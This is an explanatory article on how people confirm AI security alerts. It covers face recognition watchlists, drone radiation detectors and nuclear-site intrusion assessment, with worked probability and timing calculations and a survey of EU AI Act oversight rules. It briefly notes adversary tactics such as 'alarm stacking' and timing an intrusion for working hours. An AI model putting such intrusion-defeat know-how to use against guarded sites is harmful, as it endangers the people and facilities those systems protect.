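# Human confirmation of AI alerts in high-consequence security

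## What an AI alert is and what it means to confirm one

In security work, an AI alert is a machine's report of a possible threat. A person, called the reviewer, judges whether the report is true before anyone acts on it. Confirmation is the reviewer's judgement that it is true, and the response is the action that follows, from locking a door to sending armed officers. Reviewers check alerts from police cameras that search crowds for wanted faces, sensors along the fences of nuclear sites, and radiation detectors used by border agencies.

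*Vulnerabilities in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications and Data* (Eggers and Sample, 2020) lists face recognition for guarding a site and drones that track stolen or diverted nuclear material among the uses of AI in nuclear security. Diverted material is material that someone has removed from its declared or authorised use. A person reviewing a face recognition alert can look at the face and form their own opinion, but a person checking the drone's alert has to work from instrument readings because gamma radiation is invisible.

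A setting is high-consequence when missing a threat and responding to a false one would both do grave harm, and there is little time to find out whether the threat is real. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat* (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2025) describes both kinds of harm in its study of AI tools for detecting insiders, people who use their authorised access to harm security. Missing an insider is a lapse in the protection of nuclear material, and an employee who is wrongly flagged may lose their reputation or job. A mistaken armed response can kill. Time pressure makes both errors more likely. A guard watching a fence has to decide before an intruder reaches the building, whereas a detective comparing a suspect's photograph with an archive after a crime can take a day.

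### From sensor to response

AI alert systems with human confirmation all follow roughly the same sequence. A sensor turns something physical into data, and a model turns the data into a score. Software raises an alert if the score is above a threshold. A reviewer then confirms or dismisses the alert. If the reviewer confirms it, someone messages the responders, who act.

British Transport Police, the force that polices Britain's railways, began a pilot of live face recognition at stations in February 2026. According to its *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), the software scans faces in a "zone of recognition", the space in front of the camera where focus and light are good enough. It converts each face into a template, a numerical description of the face's features. It then compares this template with those made from a watchlist, the stored set of faces that the police are looking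 for. The list typically holds several hundred to a few thousand people. Each comparison produces a similarity score. If a score passes the threshold, the software raises an alert and displays the camera image with the watchlist image.

The British government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* describes the reviewer's task as comparing the two images and deciding whether they match. The railway force divides the task between two people. An operator at the screen assesses the alert, and an officer on the station floor makes the final decision whether to approach the person. Both have to consider whether a lowered head, dim light or the state of the system could have produced the match. The force calls this step adjudication, and the Home Office immigration officers' *IE Facial Recognition Policy* defines it in almost the same words. An alert alone does not justify an arrest or a search,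 so the officer's conversation with the person serves as a further check. At a nuclear site, the operator would sit in the central alarm station, which receives the site's alarms and video, and would radio the guard force.

Sinclair and McCormack (2026) describe a working drone-mounted sensor in *Emerging Technologies and Methods in Wide-Area Search for Nuclear Materials*. Their group at Natural Resources Canada hung a detector named ARDUO beneath a small uncrewed helicopter. The detector contains eight crystals that respond to gamma rays and partly shield one another, so the crystals facing a source detect more of them than the crystals behind. Software uses the difference to calculate the direction of the source once per second. The operator's screen shows that direction, a map of the count rate along the flight path, and an energy spectrum. The spectrum plots how many gamma rays arrived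 at each energy and reveals the isotope that emitted them.

ARDUO's operator has to interpret its display. A system that raised alerts by itself would need a score, such as how far the count exceeds natural background or how closely the spectrum resembles that of plutonium, and a threshold on that score. A reviewer with the right training would then need to assess its alerts. Draft guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), *Expert Support in the Assessment of Alarms and Alerts*, advises states on what should happen when a radiation instrument alarms. The officers on the spot make an initial assessment. If they cannot resolve the alarm, they turn to specialists, often at a remote site, who analyse the measurements and help establish whether the alarm is false, innocent or non-innocent. An innocent alarm comes from a real source of radiation that poses no threat. Sinclair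 and McCormack show one likely cause, a hospital outpatient treated with iodine-131. Their group used another gamma detector, several tens of metres away, to image the radiation from the patient, who was sitting in the driver's seat of a vehicle.

Responders need a location, and a radiation alert can be right about the material but wrong about where it is. A detector that cannot measure direction cannot distinguish a weak source close to its path from a strong one further away. Sinclair and McCormack flew ARDUO over ground containing two caesium sources of equal strength. The count rate along a single there-and-back flight suggested one strong source and perhaps a second, weak one about 30 metres to the east. But the direction readings pointed straight down at the supposedly weak source and indicated another off the flight path. *Demonstration of a new CLLBC-based gamma- and neutron-sensitive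 free-moving omnidirectional imaging detector* (2025) reports a trial in which a pilot flew a small drone over parked vehicles, one of which hid a shielded caesium source. The analysis found almost no likelihood that the source was in either neighbouring car. That is enough for a search team to choose which car to open first, which is a much milder response than an armed stop.

### Two errors by the machine, two by the reviewer

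The machine can raise an alert when there is no threat (a false alert), or it can miss a threat. The reviewer can accept a false alert (a wrong confirmation) or reject a true one (a wrong dismissal).

| What happens | A threat is present | No threat is present |
|---|---|---|
| The machine raises no alert | Missed threat | Correct silence |
| The machine raises an alert and the reviewer dismisses it | Wrong dismissal | False alert, caught |
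| The machine raises an alert and the reviewer confirms it | Correct response | Wrong confirmation |

A reviewer cannot correct a missed threat, because it never reaches them. Only a change to the machine can, and the simplest change is to lower the alert threshold. Suppose five people walk past a camera. Two are on the watchlist, and their images score 0.71 and 0.58 against their stored photographs. The other three are strangers whose best scores are 0.62, 0.40 and 0.33. With the threshold at 0.65, the camera flags one wanted person, misses the other and flags no strangers. At 0.55, it flags both wanted people and the stranger who scored 0.62. No threshold flags both wanted people without also flagging that stranger, because the stranger scored higher than one of them. Wherever the scores of threats and non-threats overlap, moving the threshold reduces either missed threats or false alerts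 but increases the other.

Radiation readings from a source and from the natural background can overlap too. Sinclair and McCormack describe a 2018 Canadian trial in which the signal from a large patch of sprayed lanthanum-140 was well below the natural background at the points where the team could view it. A threshold on total counts low enough to catch such a source would also respond to ordinary background variation. The team found the patch by combining directional images from six positions.

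British Transport Police measure the system's errors with two rates. For the true recognition rate, they put colleagues on a test watchlist, send them through the zone and count the alerts; if ten walk past and nine set off an alert, the rate is 90%. The false alert rate is the share of all the people processed who set off a false alert, and the force expects it to be 0.1% or less in most deployments. The force calculates this rate once from the software's raw output and again after the operator has discarded the alerts judged false, so the difference gives some idea of what review removes. Neither rate measures wrong dismissals. The recognition rate counts alerts before the operator reviews them, and an operator who dismissed every alert would reduce the second false alert rate to zero. The force also counts an alert as false if the operator judges it false and nobody approaches the person,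 so when an operator wrongly dismisses an alert for a wanted person, the error is recorded as the machine's.

### One face or a whole watchlist

Face recognition is used in two ways. In one-to-one checking, a person claims an identity, for example by presenting a badge, and the software compares their face with the stored picture for that identity. Baweja and colleagues describe systems of this type for background checks and visitor processing, in which a person makes the decision. In one-to-many searching, the software compares each passing face with every face on a list, without anyone claiming an identity.

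A high score is the alarming result in a watchlist search, but at a badge reader it is reassuring and a low score suggests an impostor. A guard who wants to stop more impostors at a badge reader therefore has to require a higher score, which will also turn away more genuine employees. A watchlist search also involves more comparisons. A traveller who passes a camera with a thousand-face watchlist is compared with all thousand faces, and each comparison carries some chance of an accidental resemblance. This is one reason British Transport Police want the list as short as the operation permits.

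The reviewer can also get more evidence at the badge reader, because the person is standing there and a guard can ask for a second document or telephone the employee's supervisor. A person who sets off a watchlist alert is usually walking away. An intruder alert from a camera at a nuclear site could come from either kind of check. The system may have matched a face to a list of known adversaries, or found that the face at the door does not belong to the badge's owner.

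### Why physical protection requires assessment

Specialists in physical protection, the guarding of nuclear material and plants against theft and sabotage, call confirmation "assessment" and treat it as part of detection. In the IAEA's *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems* (2021), detection begins when a sensor or guard registers something suspicious and is complete only when someone has assessed the cause. Assessment is needed because sensors also respond to harmless events. A fence sensor, for example, responds to vibration, whether it comes from an intruder, a deer or the wind. Alarms with a real physical cause but no threat behind them are called nuisance alarms. *Intrusion Alarm Assessment*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, gives the same reason for assessment and adds a second. Through assessment, the security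 force learns the number, location and weapons of the intruders, and not just which stretch of fence to go to.

The IAEA expresses the relation as a product:

probability of detection = probability of sensing × probability of assessment.

If a sensor responds to 95 of every 100 intruders and reviewers correctly recognise 90% of those, the site detects about 86. Review can therefore only reduce the share of intruders that a site detects. Its benefit is fewer mistaken responses, which lets the site run its sensors at a sensitivity that would be intolerable if guards responded to every alarm. The alternatives to review also have drawbacks. A site can remove some causes of nuisance alarms, for instance by cutting back vegetation, but not all of them. It can make the sensors less sensitive, but it will then miss more intruders. Or it can wire two different sensors together so that an alarm sounds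 only when both respond, which filters out many nuisance alarms but also lowers the probability of sensing an intruder.

Assessment also takes time. Fences and locked doors help the responders only after an intruder is detected, because obstacles passed before then give them no extra time to arrive. Suppose the remaining barriers will delay an intruder for five minutes and the guards need four to arrive. The reviewer then has one minute to confirm the alert. Even a correct confirmation is of little use after two minutes, because the guards would arrive a minute after the intruder had passed the last barrier.

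In that minute the reviewer can use several kinds of evidence. Live video is the quickest. The IAEA prefers fixed cameras for it, because a movable camera may not turn to the right spot until the intruder has left the area it covers. Replay shows the seconds before and during the alarm, which a fixed camera will have recorded but a movable one pointing elsewhere probably will not. The resolution needed depends on what the reviewer has to confirm. The IAEA suggests about 25 pixels per metre for noticing that something is there, 125 for telling a person from an animal, and 250 for identifying an individual. A reviewer with a medium-resolution camera may therefore be able to confirm that a person is at the fence, but not the name the face-recognition software has given.

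A guard's report can replace video in fog or during maintenance, but a correct assessment becomes less likely the longer the guard takes to arrive. A second sensor of a different type helps because wind that shakes a fence does not produce a warm human outline on a thermal camera. For the drone, the equivalents are another pass from a new angle, a closer look at the spectrum, or an officer with a hand-held detector. Intruders can work against the reviewer as well as the sensor. The NRC expects assessment to withstand camouflage, shadows, people crossing the zone quickly, and "alarm stacking", in which an adversary sets off many alarms in a short time.

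### In, on and after the loop

The value of having a person involved depends largely on what happens when that person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the system cannot respond until someone approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself under supervision, and the response goes ahead unless the supervisor interrupts it. A human after the loop reviews the record once the response is over and can only correct future responses.

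Overload therefore causes opposite failures. A reviewer in the loop who has too many alerts leaves true ones unanswered, which has the same effect as wrongly dismissing them. An overloaded supervisor on the loop lets false alerts trigger a response, as if someone had wrongly confirmed them.

The railway police have people in all three positions. An officer must decide on each alert before anyone approaches a passenger, a commander oversees the deployment and can suspend or end it, and a debrief follows within 31 days. Baweja and colleagues contrast identity checks, which keep a person in the loop, with biometric doors, automated screening and robotic patrols, which often act with little human intervention in the moment. Such limited intervention is easier to accept for a door than for a weapon, because a guard can open a wrongly locked door a minute later.

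A single system may also need different kinds of human oversight for different actions. Sinclair and McCormack say that an operator, "human or artificial", could follow ARDUO's direction display to a source. If software flew the drone, a person might be on the loop for steering, ready to take the controls, but in the loop for the decision to stop a vehicle the drone had found.

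## What probability theory says about when confirmation helps

Real threats to a guarded site are rare, so even a confirmed alert can be much more likely false than true. Suppose a camera scans 10,000 faces a day at a site where one real intruder appears each year. It raises an alert for 90% of intruders and 0.1% of everyone else, and 0.1% is the highest false alert rate that British Transport Police expect in most deployments. The camera raises about ten false alerts a day, or 3,650 a year, and an average of 0.9 true alerts a year, so about one alert in 4,000 is real.

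Adding a reviewer who accepts 90% of true alerts and 5% of false ones leaves 0.81 true alerts and 182.5 false ones a year. The reviewer removes 95% of the false alerts, but only about 0.4% of the confirmed alerts are real. Guards who responded to every confirmed alert would go out about every other day and meet an intruder about once in 226 call-outs.

### Why the false alerts dominate

The base rate is the frequency of real threats among all the cases examined, and neglecting it is the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) introduces the fallacy with a medical test. The test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and the disease affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

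Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, is easiest to apply here in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of this evidence if the threat is real ÷ chance of it if there is no threat)

The odds that a given face belongs to an intruder start at 1 to 3.65 million. A camera alert multiplies them by 0.9 ÷ 0.001, or 900. The reviewer's acceptance multiplies them by 0.9 ÷ 0.05, or 18. Together these raise the odds by a factor of 16,200, to only about 1 to 225.

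Even if the reviewer accepted every true alert, the share of confirmations that are real would rise only from 0.44% to 0.49%. For half of the confirmations to be real, the reviewer would have to accept only about one false alert in 4,500, or the camera would have to raise a false alert for only one face in 225,000.

Axelsson found the same pattern in software that detects intrusions into computer networks. His hypothetical installation produces 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. If the software catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches 70% of intrusions instead, the share falls only to 58%. But if it raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 1,000, only 2% of its alarms are real, even if it catches every intrusion. Axelsson expected that the officer in charge would stop caring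 about alarms if so few were real.

The absence of an alert can look more reassuring than it should. In the camera example, a person who passes without an alert has a one in 36 million chance of being an intruder, but this is mostly because intruders are so rare. If the camera missed nine intruders in ten, the chance would still be only one in four million.

Review cannot recover the 10% of intruders the camera misses, and in this example it lowers detection from 90% to 81%. In return, the site makes 3,467 fewer mistaken responses a year.

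### Skill and caution are different things

A reviewer who dismissed every alert without looking would be right 99.98% of the time in this example but stop no intruders. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to judge reviewers. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose signal detection theory instead. Psychologists use it to separate sensitivity, which is how well a person can distinguish the cases, from response bias, which is how readily they give one answer rather than the other when the evidence is uncertain.

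The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). For a reviewer of alerts:

d′ = z(share of true alerts accepted) − z(share of false alerts accepted)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance along a bell curve, in standard deviations. The reviewer in the example has a d′ of 1.28 − (−1.64), or about 2.9. The same reviewer can be stricter or more lenient without becoming better at the task. If the evidence for true and false alerts follows two bell curves of equal width, the reviewer might accept 97% of true alerts and 15% of false ones when being lenient. If the reviewer were strict enough to accept only 0.25% of false alerts, they would accept 55% of true ones.

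A fall in wrong confirmations alone therefore does not show whether reviewers have become better at telling true alerts from false ones or just less willing to confirm alerts. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models rather than people as overseers, makes the same distinction and notes that the two changes have opposite implications for design. If reviewers cannot tell true alerts from false ones, the site needs to provide better evidence, such as a sharper image. Reviewers who can tell them apart but confirm too readily or too rarely may only need clearer instructions about how serious each kind of error is.

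The machine has its own threshold for raising an alert. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed this kind of arrangement in factories, cockpits and power-plant control rooms, where an automated monitor makes preprogrammed decisions about the state of a process and a person acts as an "alerted monitor". The two are detectors in series, so the best threshold for the machine alone may be wrong for the pair.

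Suppose the site lowers the camera's threshold. The camera now detects 95% of intruders instead of 90%, but its false alert rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, so the reviewer sees 50 false alerts a day instead of ten. If the reviewer then accepts only 80% of true alerts instead of 90% because of the extra work, the site as a whole detects 76% of intruders, down from 81%.

A human and an AI working together could in principle do better than either alone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this synergy and regards it as the most demanding of three standards for oversight, above taking over when the AI fails and detecting its errors. With a reviewer who sees only alerts, the pair cannot detect more intruders than the AI alone, but the reviewer can still reduce the total harm from missed intruders and false alarms.

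### Adding a second reviewer

A site can require both reviewers to accept an alert before it acts, or let either one trigger the response. If both must accept, the chance that the site acts on an alert is the product of their acceptance rates, for true and false alerts alike. If one is enough, the chance that the site dismisses an alert is the product of their dismissal rates. The table applies both rules to the illustrative camera, assuming the second reviewer is as good as the first.

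| Arrangement | Share of intruders detected | False alerts confirmed a year | Share of confirmations that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone, every alert accepted | 90% | 3,650 | 0.02% |
| One reviewer | 81% | 182.5 | 0.4% |
| Two independent reviewers, both must accept | 73% | 9 | 7% |
| Two reviewers, both must accept, the second copies the first half the time | 77% | 96 | 0.8% |
| Two independent reviewers, either may accept | 89% | 356 | 0.2% |

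Requiring two independent acceptances cuts false confirmations from one every two days to about nine a year, but the site then misses more than a quarter of intruders. This is still much better than asking one reviewer to be stricter, because the second person brings new evidence. A single reviewer with the same skill who confirmed as few false alerts would accept only 55% of true alerts, whereas the pair accepts 81%.

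That advantage depends on the two people making mistakes independently. If the second reviewer can see the first one's answer and copies it half the time without checking the alert, the pair confirms 96 false alerts a year instead of nine. Even a careful reviewer who knows that a colleague has accepted an alert should think it more likely to be true and will need less evidence to agree, so the second acceptance partly repeats the first. The remedy is to have both reviewers record an answer before either sees the other's.

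Even reviewers who never communicate can make the same mistakes if they look at the same picture. Suppose 4% of false alerts show a near-double of someone on the watchlist, whom any reviewer would accept. Each reviewer also accepts about 1% of the remaining false alerts, so each has the same 5% error rate as before. A second reviewer catches nearly all of the first reviewer's other mistakes but none of the near-doubles, so about 146 false alerts a year are still confirmed. If the reviewers' errors on true alerts are independent, the site misses as many intruders as it would with two fully independent reviewers, and only 0.5% of the alerts it confirms are real.

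Evidence from another kind of sensor can break this link. Sandia National Labs (2025), an American government laboratory, worked with a company on software that combines data from different commercial sensors. They tested it in settings that included double fences, a shoreline and a simulated small reactor. The combination improved intruder detection and reduced nuisance alarms in every setting except a water intake. Those tests didn't involve human reviewers, but the same reasoning suggests giving the second reviewer a thermal image or a badge record instead of another copy of the face image.

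Letting either reviewer accept an alert makes most sense when acceptance leads to a further check. In the table, this rule keeps detection at 89% but produces about one false confirmation a day. That is too many for armed call-outs, but a supervisor could examine one extra case a day. A site could let either reviewer escalate an alert to the supervisor and still require two people to agree before it sends armed guards. These figures assume that both reviewers are honest, and the comparison would change if either were an insider.

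### When to act before confirming

Whether to confirm an alert before responding depends on the response as well as the alert. Let p be the chance that an alert is true, and let h and g be the chances that the reviewer accepts a true alert and a false one, respectively. F is the harm from a mistaken response, M is the harm from missing a threat, and D is the extra harm if review delays a correct response.

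If the site responds at once, it pays F whenever the alert is false. Its expected cost is:

(1 − p)F

If the site confirms first, it still pays F when the reviewer accepts a false alert. It pays M when the reviewer dismisses a true alert, and D when the reviewer accepts a true one:

(1 − p)gF + p[(1 − h)M + hD]

Confirming first is cheaper when its expected cost is lower, which simplifies to:

(1 − p)(1 − g)F > p[(1 − h)M + hD]

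The left side is the harm from the mistaken responses that review prevents, and the right side is the harm from the threats that reviewers miss or delay responding to.

Suppose that locking a door by mistake causes one unit of harm, sending armed guards to an innocent person causes 1,000, missing an intruder causes 20,000, and delay causes 5,000. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody can measure the harm of an armed confrontation exactly. With the camera and reviewer from the earlier example, confirming before locking the door prevents 0.95 units of harm per alert but adds about 1.6, so the site should lock the door at once. Confirming before sending armed guards prevents about 950 units and adds the same 1.6, so the site should confirm first.

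The decision about the door is close. If a mistaken lock caused 1.7 units of harm instead of one, confirming first would be slightly better. With ten false alerts a day, a lock at a busy entrance could easily cause that much harm. The decision about the guards would stay the same despite large changes in every number.

After a reviewer confirms an alert, the site should send guards only if the expected harm they would prevent exceeds the expected harm from a mistaken call-out. When one reviewer has accepted an alert, the chance of a real intruder is 0.44%. A late response to a real intruder prevents 15,000 units of harm (20,000 minus 5,000), so sending guards would prevent an expected 66 units and cause an expected 996. The guards should stay where they are while the reviewer seeks more evidence. If two independent reviewers work at the same time, so that the delay does not grow, and both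 accept the alert, the expected harm prevented rises to about 1,110 units and the expected harm caused falls to 926, so sending the guards is worthwhile.

A credible warning of an attack can also make one reviewer's confirmation sufficient. If the site expected one intruder a week, about 19% of the alerts that a single reviewer accepted would be real, even with the same camera and reviewer skill. That is enough to justify sending guards under the same costs. A site can therefore reasonably require two reviewers in ordinary times and one during a specific threat, if it has good grounds for believing the warning.

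*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the corresponding dilemma in computer security. Responding to every signal is expensive when few users are hackers, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The paper proposes waiting-time policies, which govern when to respond.

At a guarded site, a reversible action can make waiting for confirmation safer. Security staff can lock an inner door as soon as the camera raises an alert, review the alert, and then either unlock the door or send guards. Locking the door helps only if it holds the intruder. If it prevents all the harm from delay in the example, it reduces harm by an average of 1.1 units per alert, so locking first is worthwhile as long as a mistaken lock does less harm than that. This is probably true of an inner door that few people use.

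An action is reversible only if its harm is reversible. A locked door can trap people during a fire, and the IAEA advises that physical protection measures should not compromise safety. For a drone that may have found stolen nuclear material in a van, the comparable precaution is to keep following the van while specialists check the radiation reading. This keeps track of the van without frightening or endangering an innocent driver.

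### Confirmation has a deadline

The harm from delay rises unevenly. It may stay close to zero for several minutes and then jump once guards can no longer arrive in time. Specialists in physical protection calculate this deadline with the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption (EASI), a method Sandia developed in the 1970s. EASI estimates the chance that guards interrupt an intruder on one path before the intruder finishes.

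In *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, Bennett and Sasser (1978) show how to calculate the chance that guards interrupt an intruder. For each sensor on the intruder's path, the user multiplies three chances: that no earlier sensor has led to an alarm, that this one does, and that guards who set out after this alarm arrive in time. The user then adds up these products for all the sensors. An alarm counts only if the sensor detects the intruder and the message reaches the guards. To find the chance that the guards arrive in time, EASI compares the intruder's remaining time with the guards' response time, and assumes that each follows a bell curve.

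In one example, a saboteur crosses a fence and an open area, breaks through two locked doors and reaches a vital component. A television camera covering the open area has a 30% chance of detecting the saboteur, who then needs another 7.6 minutes. A sensor at the first door has a 97% chance, but by then only 3.6 minutes remain. A sensor at the second door also has a 97% chance, but with only six seconds remaining. Guards need four minutes on average to respond, and alarm messages get through 90% of the time. The guards have only a 35% chance of interrupting the saboteur, because the two best sensors usually detect the intrusion too late.

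Bennett and Sasser then change one number at a time. Raising the first camera's detection chance from 30% to 80% increases the chance of interruption to 75%. With the original camera, reducing the response time from four minutes to two increases the chance of interruption to 91%, because guards can now respond in time to the sensor at the first door.

If the detection figures in their example leave out assessment, it also shows that a slow reviewer can reduce the chance of interruption on this path far more than an inaccurate one. With a two-minute response and no reviewer, the chance is 91%. A reviewer who answered instantly but wrongly dismissed one true alert in ten at each sensor would reduce it to 84%. A reviewer who never made a mistake but took two minutes would reduce it to 35%, because the total response time would be four minutes again.

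The IAEA's design handbook uses a simpler version with a sharp cut-off. A sensing opportunity is "timely" if the intruder still needs longer to finish than the guards need to interrupt, counting from the first sensing. The last timely opportunity is the critical detection point. If there are K timely opportunities with detection probabilities P₁ to P_K, then:

chance of interruption = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) … (1 − P_K)

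Sensors beyond the critical detection point do not improve the chance of interrupting an intruder. Time spent reviewing an alert can move this point. In *Path Analysis (2011)*, a Sandia training exercise about an attack on a reactor building, guards who need 146 seconds to respond have a 54% chance of interrupting the intruder. The critical detection point is where the intruder runs to the building, with 164 seconds left. If the guards need only 90 seconds, the point moves to the building's vehicle doors and the chance rises to 88%. Replaying a video and telephoning a colleague might take a reviewer about 56 seconds, the difference between the two response times.

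Two more minutes of delay at the target raise the chance to 99%. With that delay in place, adding a sensor to the inner fence makes no visible difference. A site that wants to give its reviewers more time may therefore benefit more from a stronger door near the target than from another alarm at the perimeter.

The deadline also affects the cost rule. While there is time to spare, D is small and the case for confirming first is strong. Once a review would end after the critical moment, even a correct confirmation comes too late to help, so D equals M and the right side of the rule becomes pM. The reviewer's skill at recognising true alerts then no longer affects the result, and the choice is between responding at once and not responding.

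The same test works for a moving vehicle. Suppose a van that may contain stolen material will reach a crowded port in 12 minutes, and a police unit needs eight minutes to intercept it. That leaves four minutes to confirm the alert, which is enough for a second drone pass that takes three minutes but not for a laboratory analysis that takes six, unless the police can harmlessly delay the van, for example with a red traffic light.

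### The weakest assumptions

The most doubtful assumption is that reviewers keep the same error rates however many alerts they see and however rarely one is true. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *PPS Design* (2025), a set of American training slides, treats the probability of detection as partly dependent on the nuisance alarm rate and the time taken to assess an alarm. Axelsson based his expectation that operators would ignore alarms on studies of power stations, factories and ships, because nobody had run such experiments in computer intrusion detection. McCarley, in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, notes that people tend to disregard imperfect automated aids even when the advice might help. If a year of false alerts reduced the share of true alerts that the reviewer accepts from 90% to 50%, the site in the first example would detect 45% of intruders instead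 of 81%.

The assumption that errors are independent is almost as weak. The benefit of a second reviewer comes from multiplying two small error rates, so even a modest tendency to make the same mistakes removes most of it. The machine also selects the faces that most resemble those on the watchlist, so a reviewer who wrongly matches 5% of random pairs of strangers may do much worse on its alerts. The 5% in the calculation therefore has to come from a test on alerts that the machine actually raised.

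The base rate is a guess, but the main conclusion does not depend on its exact value. Many sites may go decades without a real intruder. If intruders came once a century instead of once a year, a confirmed alert would be about 100 times less likely to be real, which would make the problem worse. The sizes of the harms are also guesses, and people who would suffer different harms may reasonably disagree about them. These guesses matter most in close decisions like the one about the door.

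The calculation also treats intruders as if they arrived at random, but real ones can choose when and where to come. Axelsson repeats old advice among security specialists that an attacker should try to get past an alarm during normal working hours, when staff are used to false alarms. An average detection rate of 90% overstates the protection if an intruder can find the one entrance where the rate is 40%. EASI avoids part of this problem because the IAEA judges a site by its most vulnerable path. But Bennett and Sasser's version assumes that the times of the intruder's tasks are independent, and it relies on the user to supply realistic figures for the site, threat and conditions.

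## What laws and security standards require

Few legal texts require a site to weigh costs before it decides how to review an alert. The strictest text overall is the European Union's AI Act, which from 2 December 2027 will prohibit anyone who uses a remote face-recognition system from acting on an identification until two competent people have separately checked it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission focuses on whether a plant's assessment of alarms works. In American policing, the Constitution and each department's own policy set the limits.

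### Two people for a remote identification

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include certain uses of AI in biometrics (measuring faces, fingerprints and other bodily features), critical infrastructure, policing and border control. A supplier can't avoid these duties just by adding a human reviewer, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission issued the draft for consultation, so its examples may change.

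Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets rules for human oversight, and its first four paragraphs apply to every high-risk system. The supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The supplier can build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation using it, to carry out. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking.

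Article 14(5) adds the two-person check for remote biometric identification. The measures must ensure that the deployer takes no action or decision based on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The supplier must therefore provide a built-in step or a procedure that prevents the deployer from acting sooner.

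Both reviewers must accept an identification, but one person can dismiss an alert alone, so the rule reduces wrong confirmations and makes wrong dismissals more likely. The Act's preamble cites the serious consequences of an incorrect match for the person concerned. The rule is meant to protect people on camera, and operators who also want to catch more intruders need other measures.

The rule has no exception for minor actions. Read literally, Article 14(5) prohibits a site from locking an inner door because software has recognised a particular person, if nobody has confirmed the identification. This applies even though locking the door while someone reviews the alert can be a sensible precaution. A door that locks whenever a camera detects any person doesn't raise the same problem.

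According to DATUREX's *Recital 73* (2024), a data protection firm's copy of the relevant passage of the preamble, the two people may work for the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator. Their checks should not cause unnecessary delay, and automatic entries in the system's log can be enough to record them. Neither the article nor this passage prevents the second person from seeing the first person's answer. A second person who copied it without looking at the evidence would break the rule, but the log could look the same as if both had checked carefully.

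### Exceptions and dates

Article 14(5) exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses from the two-person check, but only where EU or national law treats the check as disproportionate. A police force therefore can't exempt itself just because the check is inconvenient. An exempt force must still meet the general oversight requirements in the rest of Article 14.

Stricter limits already apply when police use live face recognition in public places. The Act prohibits this except to search for missing people and victims of particular crimes, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or find suspects in listed serious crimes. The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Even when an exception applies, nobody should rely solely on the system's output to make a decision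 that harms a person's legal position, according to the copy of Recital 35 published by DATUREX (2024).

Police who search recorded images for a suspect generally need authorisation from a court or an administrative authority whose decision a court can review. The authorisation doesn't establish that a match is correct, so someone still has to check it.

The two-person check was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for biometrics and other stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case. The Commission's updated text marks no change to the wording of Article 14.

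Many cameras will be exempt from the two-person check for longer. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system already on the EU market before the new date has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it later. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private power company could therefore buy a watchlist camera in November 2027 and use it without the two-person check for as long as no one substantially modifies it.

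### Which alerts the rule covers

The Act defines remote biometric identification as identifying people "without their active involvement, typically at a distance", by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. A badge gate that compares an employee's face with the stored picture for that badge falls outside this definition, because the employee claims an identity and knowingly presents their face.

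The draft guidelines also exclude a gate at a power plant that compares a person's face with those of everyone allowed to enter, although this is technically a one-to-many search. The person's active involvement seems to matter more than the number of comparisons. According to DATUREX's copy of Recital 17, the Act excludes identity checks for access because they are likely to have only a minor impact on people's rights. Remote systems, by contrast, may process the biometric data of many people who take no active part.

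A camera on a plant's wall or ceiling that checks passing faces against a watchlist falls within the definition. A notice about the camera doesn't make people active participants, according to the European Commission, and the definition covers private property as well as public places. Private guards at such a plant would normally need two people to confirm an identification, because the exception covers policing and border work, not site security in general.

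The draft is less clear about gates that also search for wanted people. In one example, a border gate compares a traveller's face with their passport and simultaneously with a criminal database. The Commission classes this as remote identification, even though the traveller has stepped up to the gate. In another, people enter a fenced area at a public event by facing a scanner that checks them against a terrorism watchlist. The Commission classes this system as not remote because it considers the people actively involved. A power plant that added a watchlist to its badge gate could find support for either classification. Using two reviewers for watchlist matches would be safer until the final guidelines resolve this.

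The EU AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If guards used an AI camera both for national security and to catch ordinary trespassers, the exclusion would not apply. According to an investigation described in Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions as ban on high-risk AI systems*, several member states, led by France, campaigned for the national security exemptions.

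| System | Does the two-person check apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Badge gate checking one claimed identity | No | The person takes part in the check |
| Ceiling camera searching a watchlist at a private plant | Yes, if the system is new or substantially modified after 2 December 2027 | It identifies people who take no active part |
| Face recognition used only for national security | No | The AI Act excludes it |
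| Thermal camera detecting a trespasser | No | It detects a person without identifying them |
| Drone measuring gamma rays | No | It collects no biometric data |

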